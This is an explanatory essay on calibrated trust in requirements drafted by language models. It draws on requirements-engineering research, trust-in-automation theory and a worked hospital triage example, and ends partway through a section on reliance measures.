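# Calibrated Trust in AI-Generated Requirements

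## Generated requirements and the claim made for them

Some researchers have set calibrated trust as a goal for tools that draft requirements with language models. A requirement states what a system must do, or a quality or constraint it must meet. Trust is calibrated when people trust a tool as much as it deserves for the task at hand. This matters because a language model can turn an hour of conversation, or a statute, into a page of tidy requirements, and someone then has to decide how many of them to trust.

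### What a requirement is and where it comes from

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the standard glossary for a professional certificate in the field, gives three senses of "requirement": a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system must have, and the written record of either. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or whom the system affects. In ordinary practice, the three senses usually occur together. For example, a nurse has a need, an analyst works out what the system must do to meet it, and somebody writes that down. A language model can produce the written record when no stakeholder has such a need, and this causes much of the difficulty with generated requirements.

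Requirements engineering is the work of eliciting, analysing, specifying, validating and managing requirements. In elicitation, engineers gather requirements from people, documents, existing systems and observation. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) argues for dialogue at this stage, because collecting what stakeholders say does not produce a shared understanding of what they need. In analysis, engineers work out what the material means and where it conflicts, and stakeholders who want incompatible things have to negotiate. In specification, engineers write an organised set of requirements, and in validation they check it against the stakeholders' needs. Management covers storing and changing requirements and tracing each one back to its origin and forward to the design, code and tests that depend on it.

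Agile teams, which build software in short cycles, often write requirements as user stories. A user story briefly describes a need from the user's point of view, usually in the form "As a [role], I want [something] so that [benefit]". It comes with acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished feature must satisfy before stakeholders accept it, so testers know exactly what to check.

Validation means checking that a requirement states what stakeholders need, while verification means checking that a product meets its requirements. A product can pass verification and still be useless if its requirements described something nobody needed. Glinz also uses "verification" for checking that a requirement is properly documented and meets quality criteria such as being unambiguous and testable. The glossary uses "adequacy" for the quality that validation protects, the degree to which a requirement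 expresses the stakeholders' "true and agreed desires and needs". A reader can judge a requirement's clarity from its text alone, but judging its adequacy also requires knowing what the stakeholders want and need.

### How a language model drafts a requirement

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from its input and the patterns it learned in training. To generate requirements with one, a developer supplies source material, instructions describing a good requirement, and usually a template and a few worked examples. Source material varies in what it can prove about anyone's needs.

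In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) started from twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They gave the transcripts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with thirteen quality criteria for user stories, the story template, some examples, and a rule to extract only requirements that the speakers had stated. The model produced a list of user stories, each with a timestamp and the excerpt it was based on. In one interview, for instance, a speaker said it would help to see analysts' performance in one place and to identify recurring questions on the messaging platform. The model turned this into a story about automatically extracting and sorting help requests so that team leads could see gaps in knowledge.

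Requirements can also be generated from source code instead of conversation. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) split two code bases into overlapping chunks of 100 lines and had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, draft candidate requirements from a few chunks at a time. Each candidate came with reasons, relevant files and a confidence value. A second step searched the whole code base for evidence that the code implements the candidate, and human evaluators judged the result. The researchers wanted datasets for research and concluded that the method is not yet viable without human supervision. It also has a limit that a better model would not remove. Code shows what a program does, so if the program does something by mistake, a requirement drawn faithfully from the code records the mistake as intended.

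A legal text binds developers whether or not any stakeholder likes it, so the doubt about requirements generated from one is mostly whether the provision applies to the system and whether the output states it correctly. *Trustworthy Requirements Generation for EU AI Act Compliance* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, 2026), a doctoral paper, presents TERE4AI, a tool that takes a plain-language description of an AI system, retrieves provisions of the European Union's AI Act and outputs requirements with citations. The tool runs four model-based agents that follow the phases of requirements engineering. Its "validation" agent checks that the requirements cover the relevant articles and do not conflict. This check is useful, but it examines only text and involves no stakeholders, so it is not validation in Glinz's sense.

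Generated requirements read well whatever their source, but this is little evidence that they are correct. The prompt already contains the template and the quality criteria, so a wrong user story has the same form as a right one. At the best of four settings, 73 per cent of the stories that Sivakumar and colleagues' tool extracted as stated requirements matched their reference list. In about two-thirds of the false ones, a speaker had only mentioned doing something by hand. One interviewee said that staff reviewed performance data manually and that this could take a lot of time. The tool produced a story in which that role wanted to automate the review, although the prompt contained a rule against this inference. The researchers acknowledge that automating the review may be a good idea, but the story uses the words "I want" when no one had said they wanted it. Other false stories came from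 talk about automation the company already had, and from speakers checking a fact with "right?". The tool extracted only 22 stories at that setting, about six of them false, and all came from one company, so the results are better evidence of how the error arises than of how often it does.

*Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives the same warning about acceptance criteria, which can look fluent and correct while omitting an important constraint or resting on an unsupported assumption. Readers can understandably miss these problems. An exact figure in a requirement written by a person is weak evidence of care, because it often came from a conversation or a measurement, but a model can produce exact figures without either.

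### An invented example

The following case is an invention. A hospital wants a triage system, software that helps staff decide which patients need attention first. The notes from a meeting with stakeholders say "alert staff quickly". From those notes a language model produces this requirement:

> The system shall notify the duty physician within 60 seconds when oxygen saturation falls below 90 per cent.

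This requirement is much better worded than the notes by the usual tests. It has a trigger, a recipient and a deadline, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. But the model added both numbers, which nobody at the meeting had supplied. It also replaced "staff" with "duty physician" and made oxygen saturation the trigger.

The 60-second limit may be right, or it may be far too long. The nurses may also have meant that the alert should reach whoever stands nearest. If the hospital treated many patients with chronic lung disease, whose readings can hover around 90 per cent for long stretches, the alarm would go off all day and staff would learn to ignore it. Verification would miss these problems, because the test passes if a reading of 89 per cent triggers a message after 40 seconds. Validation could catch them if the person doing it asks where 60 and 90 came from, as well as whether the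 sentence is clear.

### What a wrong requirement costs

If nobody asks about the numbers, designers pick a messaging service that is fast enough for 60 seconds, programmers write 90 into the code, and testers build their cases around both. The tests then agree with the code because both come from the same sentence, so a clean test run is no evidence that the sentence was right. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, quote the software writer Steve McConnell as saying that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, describe how defective requirements that survive review in systems engineering lead to design rework, delays and cost overruns.

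How much more a late fix costs is disputed. Some of the steepest figures come from *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a study with a NASA lead author. It sets the cost of fixing a requirements error at 1 unit in the requirements phase, 3 to 8 units in design, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. Stecklein and colleagues assumed a project like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, and one of their three methods used a hypothetical project. Later writers can omit the ranges when they repeat the figures. Shefa and colleagues, citing this study and another, give roughly 8 times in design and over 1,500 times in operation, leaving out the lower bounds of 3 and 29.

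Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in the records of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise. For errors that entered at the requirements stage, the median time to fix was 13 minutes in requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing, and their statistical tests did not distinguish between these values. They also checked the nine sources that Stecklein and colleagues had listed as earlier studies of error costs and found that only one used real project data.

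This is a good reason not to attach a multiplier to the hospital's error, but it doesn't make the error less of a concern. The 171 projects were mostly small or medium-sized, and all followed the Team Software Process, which has reviews built in. Their records stop before delivery, so they don't cover operation, where the NASA range is widest. Such records can also miss errors in generated requirements, because developers log a defect only when somebody notices it. A threshold that nobody asked for, and that every test confirms, might not be logged before a ward starts using the system.

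### The claim and its three parts

Siqueira de Cerqueira argues that language models need "trustworthiness-enhancing strategies" because they are unreliable on legal questions. The paper names knowledge graph grounding, which ties the output to a structured store of source text; multi-agent collaboration, in which several model-based agents do separate jobs; and human-in-the-loop validation, in which a person must accept, edit or reject a requirement before it is final. Siqueira de Cerqueira writes that such strategies "enable calibrated trust", "allowing users to appropriately rely on AI outputs while maintaining oversight".

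That wording contains three claims. The reliability claim, implied by the phrase "trustworthiness-enhancing", is that the strategies make the output more reliable. The trust claim is that users' trust comes to match that reliability. The oversight claim is that people can still understand, question, override and answer for what the tool produces.

Reliability, calibrated trust and oversight can each be present while another is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better grounding cuts the wrong requirements in the triage project from 30 in 100 to 10, and the analysts are so impressed that they stop checking. The tool is more reliable, but the analysts now trust it too much. All 10 errors go through, whereas a wary team might have caught 25 of the original 30 and missed only 5. Now suppose instead that grounding changes nothing, but the analysts learn from experience that about a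 third of the output is wrong and check it accordingly. Their trust is then calibrated even though the tool is poor. Oversight can lapse even when the tool is good and its users are sensible. After a year of rightly accepting nearly everything, a team may have nobody left who can explain why the threshold is 90.

Claims about reliability, trust and oversight need different evidence. Researchers can test reliability by comparing outputs with a sound reference. To test trust, they have to observe whether users accept good requirements and reject bad ones. Oversight also depends on whether people keep the knowledge, time and authority to intervene, which a score for output quality does not measure.

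Siqueira de Cerqueira reports some evidence for the first claim only. In an earlier study of multi-agent collaboration for assessing the ethics of AI systems, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues found that combining several strategies made the output more reliable. The paper reports no results yet on users' trust or on oversight. For the sentence about calibrated trust, it cites a bibliometric analysis, a study of patterns in publications, in which the same author and colleagues identified 20 strategies. That analysis catalogues what researchers propose, which cannot by itself show that the strategies work on users. The tool has not yet been evaluated. The plan is to compare a model with and without the knowledge graph and to have a review by legal experts, which would provide evidence about reliability. Interviews and surveys with developers would provide evidence about trust. The plan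 has no separate measure of oversight. Human-in-the-loop validation is prominent in the claim but is not among the six strategies the paper lists for the tool.

Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Synergy in Requirements Engineering*, have similar ambitions for a tool that drafts acceptance criteria. Their principles include human-in-the-loop validation and "stakeholder trust calibration". They also leave testing for later, planning workshops with 8 to 10 practitioners, a comparison with manual work on 20 user stories, and a longer trial with an engineering team. But they explain trust calibration as making the model adjustable to different stakeholders' needs and concerns, whereas Siqueira de Cerqueira wants users to rely on the tool only as much as its reliability warrants. A hospital could adjust its triage assistant to suit each analyst, and some analysts could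 still wrongly believe that the 60-second figure came from the nurses.

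## What calibrated trust means

An analyst who wrongly believes that the nurses asked for the 60-second limit trusts the triage tool more than it deserves. Researchers who study trust in machines distinguish the analyst's attitude (how much they trust the tool) from a property of the tool (how much trust it deserves) and from the analyst's behaviour (what they do next). Calibrated trust makes little sense without these distinctions.

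### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because an analyst would not need trust if they could confirm every requirement at a glance or if nobody was going to build from the list.

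Trustworthiness is how far the tool merits trust, whatever anyone thinks of it. For a tool that drafts requirements, a rough measure is the share of its requirements that are sound, meaning that the stakeholders, if asked, would agree that they state what they need. That share depends on the task, so a tool may do well on interview transcripts and badly on statutes.

Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so intentions and circumstances can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

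Any of the three can change without the others. Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the triage tool with a worse one without telling anyone. The tool becomes less trustworthy, but the analysts' trust and habits stay the same. Trust can also change on its own, because people respond to things unrelated to capability. Lee and See cite research in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. They also cite an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate cancelled this slowdown.

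A deadline can change reliance without changing trust. An analyst may accept a tool's last 30 requirements because the team needs them by five o'clock, even though neither the tool nor her doubts about it have changed. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See report that operators with little confidence in their own skill were more inclined to leave control to the automation. Similarly, an analyst who is new to hospitals might accept a clinical threshold because she is much less confident in her own judgment than her colleagues are in theirs, even though she trusts the tool no more than they do.

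### Misuse, disuse and the idea of a match

In a 1997 paper on how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse as relying on it too much. The opposite failure is disuse, or rejecting what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. With generated requirements, misuse would be accepting the invented 90 per cent threshold, and disuse would be throwing out a correct user story because a model wrote it.

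Unlike misuse and disuse, which are behaviours, calibrated trust is an attitude. The idea goes back to Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits Muir with the view that trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly with a system's objective capabilities and actual performance, and adds that the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects this state.

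Matching trust to capability is a sensible ideal, but the absence of misuse is poor evidence that the two match. If the hospital made a second analyst compare every requirement with the meeting notes, bad requirements might stop getting through even with a team that trusted the tool blindly. An analyst can also correctly judge that a requirement is shaky but let it through because she has no time to look into it. Lee and See are more careful here, and write that overtrust *may* lead to misuse and distrust *may* lead to disuse.

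### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a tool and the tool's capability. On their graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust falls on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. They define two other properties of trust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function of the tool, or to its capability at a particular time, instead of to the tool in general.

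Calibration alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. A tool drafts 100 requirements for the hospital. Sixty are functional requirements, which state what the system must do, and 40 are quality requirements, which state how well it must do it, for instance how fast or how securely. Fifty-seven of the functional requirements and 23 of the quality requirements are sound. In total, 80 requirements are sound and 20 are faulty, and 17 of the faulty ones are quality requirements.

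A reviewer who is 80 per cent confident in every requirement on the list is exactly right on average. But 95 per cent of the 60 functional requirements are sound, so her confidence in those is 15 points too low, and only 57.5 per cent of the 40 quality requirements are sound, so her confidence in those is 22.5 points too high. The errors cancel because 60 × 15 and 40 × 22.5 both equal 900. The tool's capability differs by 37.5 points between the two types, but her trust is the same for both. This is the extreme case of poor resolution, and it gives her no basis for choosing which requirements to check first.

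A second reviewer is 95 per cent confident in the functional requirements and 57.5 per cent confident in the quality ones. His average is also 80, so a study that compared only average confidence with average quality would give the same result for both reviewers. A third notices that the quality requirements are weaker but adjusts only slightly, to 82 per cent for the functional requirements and 77 for the quality ones, which again averages 80. She has some functional specificity, because she distinguishes the two types, but little resolution, because her trust differs by only 5 points between them while capability differs by 37.5.

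The difference matters when time is short. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 40 requirements carefully, that a careful check always finds any fault that is there, and that she accepts whatever she doesn't check unless she distrusts everything.

| Attitude | What the reviewer does | Faulty requirements accepted | Sound requirements discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket trust | Accepts all 100 unchecked | 20 | 0 |
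| Blanket distrust | Rejects all 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Uniform 80 per cent confidence | Checks 40 at random | 12 on average | 0 |
| Trust that differs by type | Checks the 40 quality requirements | 3 | 0 |

Trust helps a reviewer when it is close to complete for some outputs and low for others. Being equally cautious about every output is better than blanket trust, but on average it uses 24 of the 40 random checks on functional requirements, where only one in 20 is faulty.

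Even the second reviewer's trust is fairly coarse, because he knows that 17 of the 40 quality requirements are faulty but can't tell which ones before checking. To calibrate his trust more finely, he would need a cue that varies between requirements, such as whether a number in the requirement also appears in the notes. That cue would make the 60-second limit stand out immediately.

The example also illustrates a trade-off Lee and See describe between trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. They suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice. A rival tool might get 90 of 100 requirements right but scatter its 10 faults with no pattern. With 40 checks, the reviewer would find 4 of the faults on average and accept the other 6. With the less accurate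 tool, whose faults cluster among the quality requirements, she accepts only 3, so fewer errors remain in the specification. That tool is still not better overall, because she has to repair 17 requirements instead of 4.

### Trust that keeps up with change

Temporal specificity is how closely a person's trust follows changes in the tool's capability. It is easy to overlook because a specification looks finished, but the tool's capability can change from week to week, as when the vendor updates the model or the team moves from long transcripts to sketchy notes. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only the tool's capability over the long run.

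Lee and See report a time-series analysis of operators' trust in an automatic controller. A fault lowered trust most at first and had a smaller effect that lingered, a pattern that fits a first-order differential equation. The equation accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in how the operators relied on the automation. A minimal equation of this kind is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is capability and τ is the time constant, which sets how slowly trust catches up. Say that an update cuts the share of sound requirements from 80 to 60 per cent and that τ is four weeks. The reviewer starts with 20 points too much trust. After four weeks the excess has shrunk to 20/e, or about 7 points, and by then she may have approved several hundred requirements.

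Four weeks may well be optimistic. A plant operator can watch a controller go wrong, but a faulty requirement can sit in a specification for months and look like a sound one. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The same can happen to a reviewer who has stopped checking, because she mostly learns about the faults she looks for. Blanket distrust also reinforces itself, since people who don't use a system learn little about what it can do. Requirements tools have an advantage here because an analyst can compare the drafts with the notes without accepting any of them.

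### Model calibration is a different thing

Some tools attach a confidence value to each requirement. A model is calibrated when those values match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 requirements marked 80 per cent are sound. Calibration is a property of the model and does not depend on whether anybody reads the values.

Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. If the tool marks the functional requirements at 95 per cent and the quality ones at 57.5, the model is well calibrated, but an analyst who ignores the marks and accepts everything is not. If the tool marks every requirement at 99 per cent, the model is poorly calibrated, but an analyst with a year's experience of it can still be well calibrated by discounting the marks and knowing where the faults usually lie. If the tool marked all 100 requirements at 80 per cent, the values would be right on average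 but no more useful for choosing what to check than the first reviewer's uniform confidence.

Siqueira de Cerqueira's tool for the EU AI Act displays confidence indicators, and a planned study with developers will test whether users calibrate their reliance to them. Following the indicators closely would be appropriate reliance only if the indicators were accurate; otherwise, it would be evidence of miscalibrated trust.

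### Building trust and calibrating it

Much of the interest in trust comes from people who want others to adopt a system, and they tend to treat low trust as the problem. In *Addressing trust requirements*, Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot in which several model-based agents together answer employees' questions about human resources. They cite Lee and See on avoiding both too much trust and too little. But they also write that it is crucial to design systems that "actively build user trust", and give a lack of trust as one reason companies are slow to adopt such systems.

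Their evaluation covered both the chatbot's trustworthiness and people's attitudes toward it. The chatbot scored at least 0.86 on measures that included faithfulness to the source documents and resistance to adversarial prompts. Nine of the eleven participants who used the prototype endorsed it as ready for deployment. Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce the chatbot, but neither shows whether those nine participants would notice a wrong answer about parental leave.

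Raising people's trust in a tool also calibrates it when they trust the tool less than it deserves. If analysts think 50 per cent of the triage tool's output is sound and the true figure is 80 per cent, raising their trust helps them. A designer who raises it above 80 per cent makes them worse at their job. Lee and See give designers this rule: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

### Trust while maintaining oversight

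Siqueira de Cerqueira claims that calibrated trust lets users rely appropriately on a tool's output "while maintaining oversight". The paper notes that others have framed calibrated trust in AI outputs with the best-known model of trust in organisations, but that model makes it awkward to combine trust with oversight. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They treat monitoring as a way of not taking a risk in the relationship, and propose that researchers who measure such risk taking score monitoring in reverse. On that scale, the more carefully an analyst checks the output, the less trustingly she behaves. A tool that led its users both to trust it and to keep overseeing it would therefore seem to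 have conflicting effects on them.

The conflict between trust and oversight is smaller than it looks, but it remains. "Irrespective of the ability to monitor" means that the willingness to be vulnerable must not depend on being able to monitor, but it doesn't forbid monitoring. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from the risk taking that results from it. An analyst could be willing to accept the tool's requirements unchecked, and check them only because the hospital's rules require it. She would then both trust the tool and oversee it. But most people who want oversight want it because the tool makes mistakes, and an analyst who checks for that reason is, to the extent that she checks, unwilling to be vulnerable.

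Close supervision may also produce behavior that looks like trust but isn't. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls remove the risk. In their model, a person acts on trust when it exceeds the perceived risk of the situation. A strict review stage lowers that risk, so analysts may accept more of the tool's drafts without trusting it more. Someone who counted accepted requirements would then mistake the effect of the review stage for growing trust.

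One defense of the phrase is that trust covers only what people leave unchecked. The reviewer who checks 40 quality requirements and lets 60 functional ones through is overseeing the tool on the 40 and trusting it on the 60, where she is vulnerable to three faults. This fits the model well, since Mayer and colleagues insist that "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?" There is still room for trust when a person validates every requirement, as in human-in-the-loop validation, because she inspects only what the tool has written. If the nurses asked for a way to silence false alarms and the tool left it out, careful review of the 100 drafts may not reveal the gap. Unless she goes back to the notes, she is trusting the tool to have been complete.

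"Reliance" describes what people do but not why they do it, so anyone who wants to predict their behavior also needs a word for the attitude, such as "trust". Two analysts may each check 40 requirements, one because she doubts the tool and the other because her manager counts the checks. When the manager is away, only the first is likely to keep checking. Some might still prefer to speak only of reliance. Siqueira de Cerqueira writes that users "appropriately rely" on the outputs, and Lee and See's subtitle is "Designing for appropriate reliance". Reliance comes in degrees, so an analyst can rely on a draft as a starting point and still check its numbers. Researchers can also observe reliance and compare it with what the analyst should have done.

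The object of trust can also be the whole process, including the reviewer. The head of the emergency department may never read the requirements. She trusts that the tool, the analysts and the review stage will together produce a specification that suits her ward, and since she doesn't monitor them, her attitude fits the definition of Mayer and colleagues. This works for people outside the process, but Siqueira de Cerqueira's claim concerns the tool's users, who are inside it. The department head's trust can also be misplaced in another way, because she may be the last to find out if the reviewer has stopped checking. She is assuming that the reviewer's trust in the tool is appropriate. Lee and See call this kind of confidence in other people's trust "meta trust", and describe automation that several people manage together as largely unexplored.

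An analyst is best understood as trusting the tool with the requirements she doesn't check and overseeing the rest. Calibrated trust helps her decide which ones to check. On this reading, trust and oversight are compatible, but the more requirements she trusts to the tool, the fewer she checks. Checking fewer is reasonable when her trust is based on how well the tool has performed, but dangerous when it is based on something else.

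### Whether anyone can trust a tool

According to Mayer and colleagues, trust depends on how people perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skill that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. In their example, a mentor is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee, so the mentor may use a mistake the employee confides in whatever way helps the company most.

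Ability applies easily to software. The triage tool, however, has no good or bad intentions toward the nurses, and it doesn't hold principles as a colleague might. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties whom people perceive "to act and react with volition". They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust it, because the weather is not a party to any relationship. On a strict reading, their model therefore doesn't cover the triage tool, although a fluent chatbot might meet the definition for an analyst who sees intentions in it.

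Philosophers have a related argument that people can rely on software but not trust it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by what happens when it fails. When a shelf we rely on collapses, we can be disappointed but not betrayed, as we could be by a friend who lets us down. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, then an analyst relies on the triage tool and trusts, at most, the people who built it.

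Lee and See accept that automation lacks intentions, which they consider a fundamental difficulty in applying research on trust between people to machines. They replace the three factors with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. A tool built to extract stated needs from transcripts may do that very well, but an analyst who asks it to fill the gaps in a page of notes is using it outside its purpose. Lee and See add that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so analysts can ask about the vendor's benevolence and integrity. This is worth asking because a vendor may profit when analysts accept drafts quickly.

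The factors are hard to judge separately. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked people to judge managers, loan applicants, babysitters and others from written descriptions. The participants' ratings of competence, benevolence and integrity were highly correlated, as if each rating came from a general impression of a good person. These were judgements of people, so they are only weak evidence of how people judge tools. But if analysts judge software in the same way, a tool's helpful tone could make them think it is more accurate.

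*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) avoids the question of benevolence by making trust depend on a contract. A user trusts an AI system when she expects it to uphold some explicit or implicit contract and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it doesn't. For the triage tool, a contract might be that every number in a requirement comes from the meeting notes. The system doesn't need good will to meet this contract, and it can fail without betraying anyone. The contract gives the analyst a definite expectation that can prove right or wrong, though a philosopher might object, perhaps correctly, that this is only reliance with the terms written down.

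They also call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, a condition that goes beyond a match between trust and capability. Suppose the reviewer got her figure of 80 per cent from the vendor's brochure, and 80 per cent of the output happens to be sound. Her trust is calibrated on average, but by luck, and it will stay at 80 per cent when the next update makes the tool worse. Researchers could test for this by making the tool less reliable without announcing it and checking whether her trust falls.

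## Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

A reviewer's trust may rise and fall with the quality of a tool, but the designers receive only the requirements she accepted. She relies on the tool appropriately when she uses its output where that is the better choice, and overrides or checks it otherwise. Researchers have proposed several ways to score reliance, which differ in which decisions count as mistakes.

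### Two reviewers, one list

The earlier invented list of 100 generated requirements has 80 sound and 20 defective ones. A reviewer who has to accept or reject each one can accept a sound requirement, reject a sound one, accept a defective one, or reject a defective one.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requirement | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Defective requirement | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

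The overreliance rate is the share of defective requirements that a reviewer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of sound requirements that the reviewer rejects. Suppose reviewer A accepts 76 sound requirements and 14 defective ones, while reviewer B accepts 60 sound requirements and 2 defective ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 14 of 20 = 70% | 2 of 20 = 10% |
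| Underreliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 20 of 80 = 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 62% |
| Right decisions | 82 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

A discards very little good work but lets most defects through, while B stops nearly all defects but discards a quarter of the good work.

The acceptance rates don't show this. Anyone who accepts 90 of these requirements lets through between 10 and 20 defective ones, while someone who accepts 62 could let through anywhere from 0 to 20. A manager who knew that 80 per cent of the list was sound might even prefer A, whose acceptance rate is closer to 80.

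Counting right decisions is not much better, because someone who accepted the whole list without reading it would make 80 right decisions, more than B. When most of the output is sound, anything that makes people accept more of it tends to raise this score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent).

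Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a defective requirement does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, A's mistakes do 14*k* + 4 units of harm and B's do 2*k* + 20, so B is better once *k* is above 4/3. For most requirements *k* is probably much higher, because a team can often redraft a rejected requirement in minutes.

A trust questionnaire wouldn't reliably separate A from B either. Both might give the tool five out of seven, A because the drafts read well and B because she likes having something to correct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The scores explained about 18 per cent of the variation in following, and how often people follow advice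 doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and concluded that trust scores cannot replace such measures. It also found that researchers have not agreed on which objective measures to use.

### When a check is worth its cost

The table classifies reliance by outcome, so every accepted defect counts as overreliance, even if the reviewer had good reason not to check it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on what the person could expect beforehand. Reviewers need a strategy-graded rule for deciding what to check.

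Let *p* be the chance that a requirement is defective, *d* the chance that a review catches the defect if there is one, *L* the loss if the defect gets through, and *c* the cost of the review. If she accepts the requirement unchecked, the expected loss is *pL*. If she reviews it, she pays *c* and still misses a share 1 − *d* of the defects, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Reviewing is cheaper when

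*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p*·*d*·*L* > *c*.

Suppose the triage tool has drafted the wording of a screen label and the threshold for an alarm. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being defective, and a half-hour review catches 60 per cent of defects. A defective label would take 2 hours to fix, and a defective threshold 400.

| | Screen label | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
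| Expected saving from review (*p*·*d*·*L*) | 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.06 hours | 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 = 12 hours |
| Cost of review (*c*) | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Better choice | Accept unchecked | Review |

The reviewer is right to trust both drafts equally, because each has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. But she should review the threshold and accept the label unchecked, because reviewing the label would save less than four minutes on average. Calibrated trust gives her *p*, but she also needs *d*, *L* and *c* to decide whether to review a draft.

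For the label, a review would be worthwhile only if *p* were above about 42 per cent. For the threshold, she could reasonably skip the review only if *p* were below about 1 in 480. With *p*, *d* and *c* as given, a review is worthwhile when the loss, *L*, is more than about 17 hours, so she only needs a good idea of whether *L* is above or below that. This helps because nobody can estimate the loss from a bad alarm precisely, and hours of rework leave out any harm to patients.

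The rule leaves out a cost that matters for someone like reviewer B, who rejects sound requirements. If *f* is the chance that a review wrongly condemns a sound requirement and *R* is the cost of replacing it, review pays when

*p*·*d*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*R*.

With B's *f* of 0.25 and an *R* of one hour, this adds about 14 minutes to each review. That doesn't affect the alarm but might affect a borderline case.

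After one review at the threshold, the chance that a defect remains is about 2 per cent, and a second review that also caught 60 per cent of defects would save about 5 hours on average. This assumes that the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's. If both reviewers compare the draft with the same incomplete notes, they are likely to miss the same defects, and the second review may save almost no time. A team can estimate *p* from defects in the tool's past output, and *d* by planting known defects and measuring the share its reviewers find.

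### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to scoring people only on whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A person who accepts right advice may have recognised that it was right or already held the same view. To separate these cases, they ask each person to answer before and after seeing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They drop the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because those don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

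The remaining four combinations give two measures:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) ÷ (cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice) ÷ (cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong)

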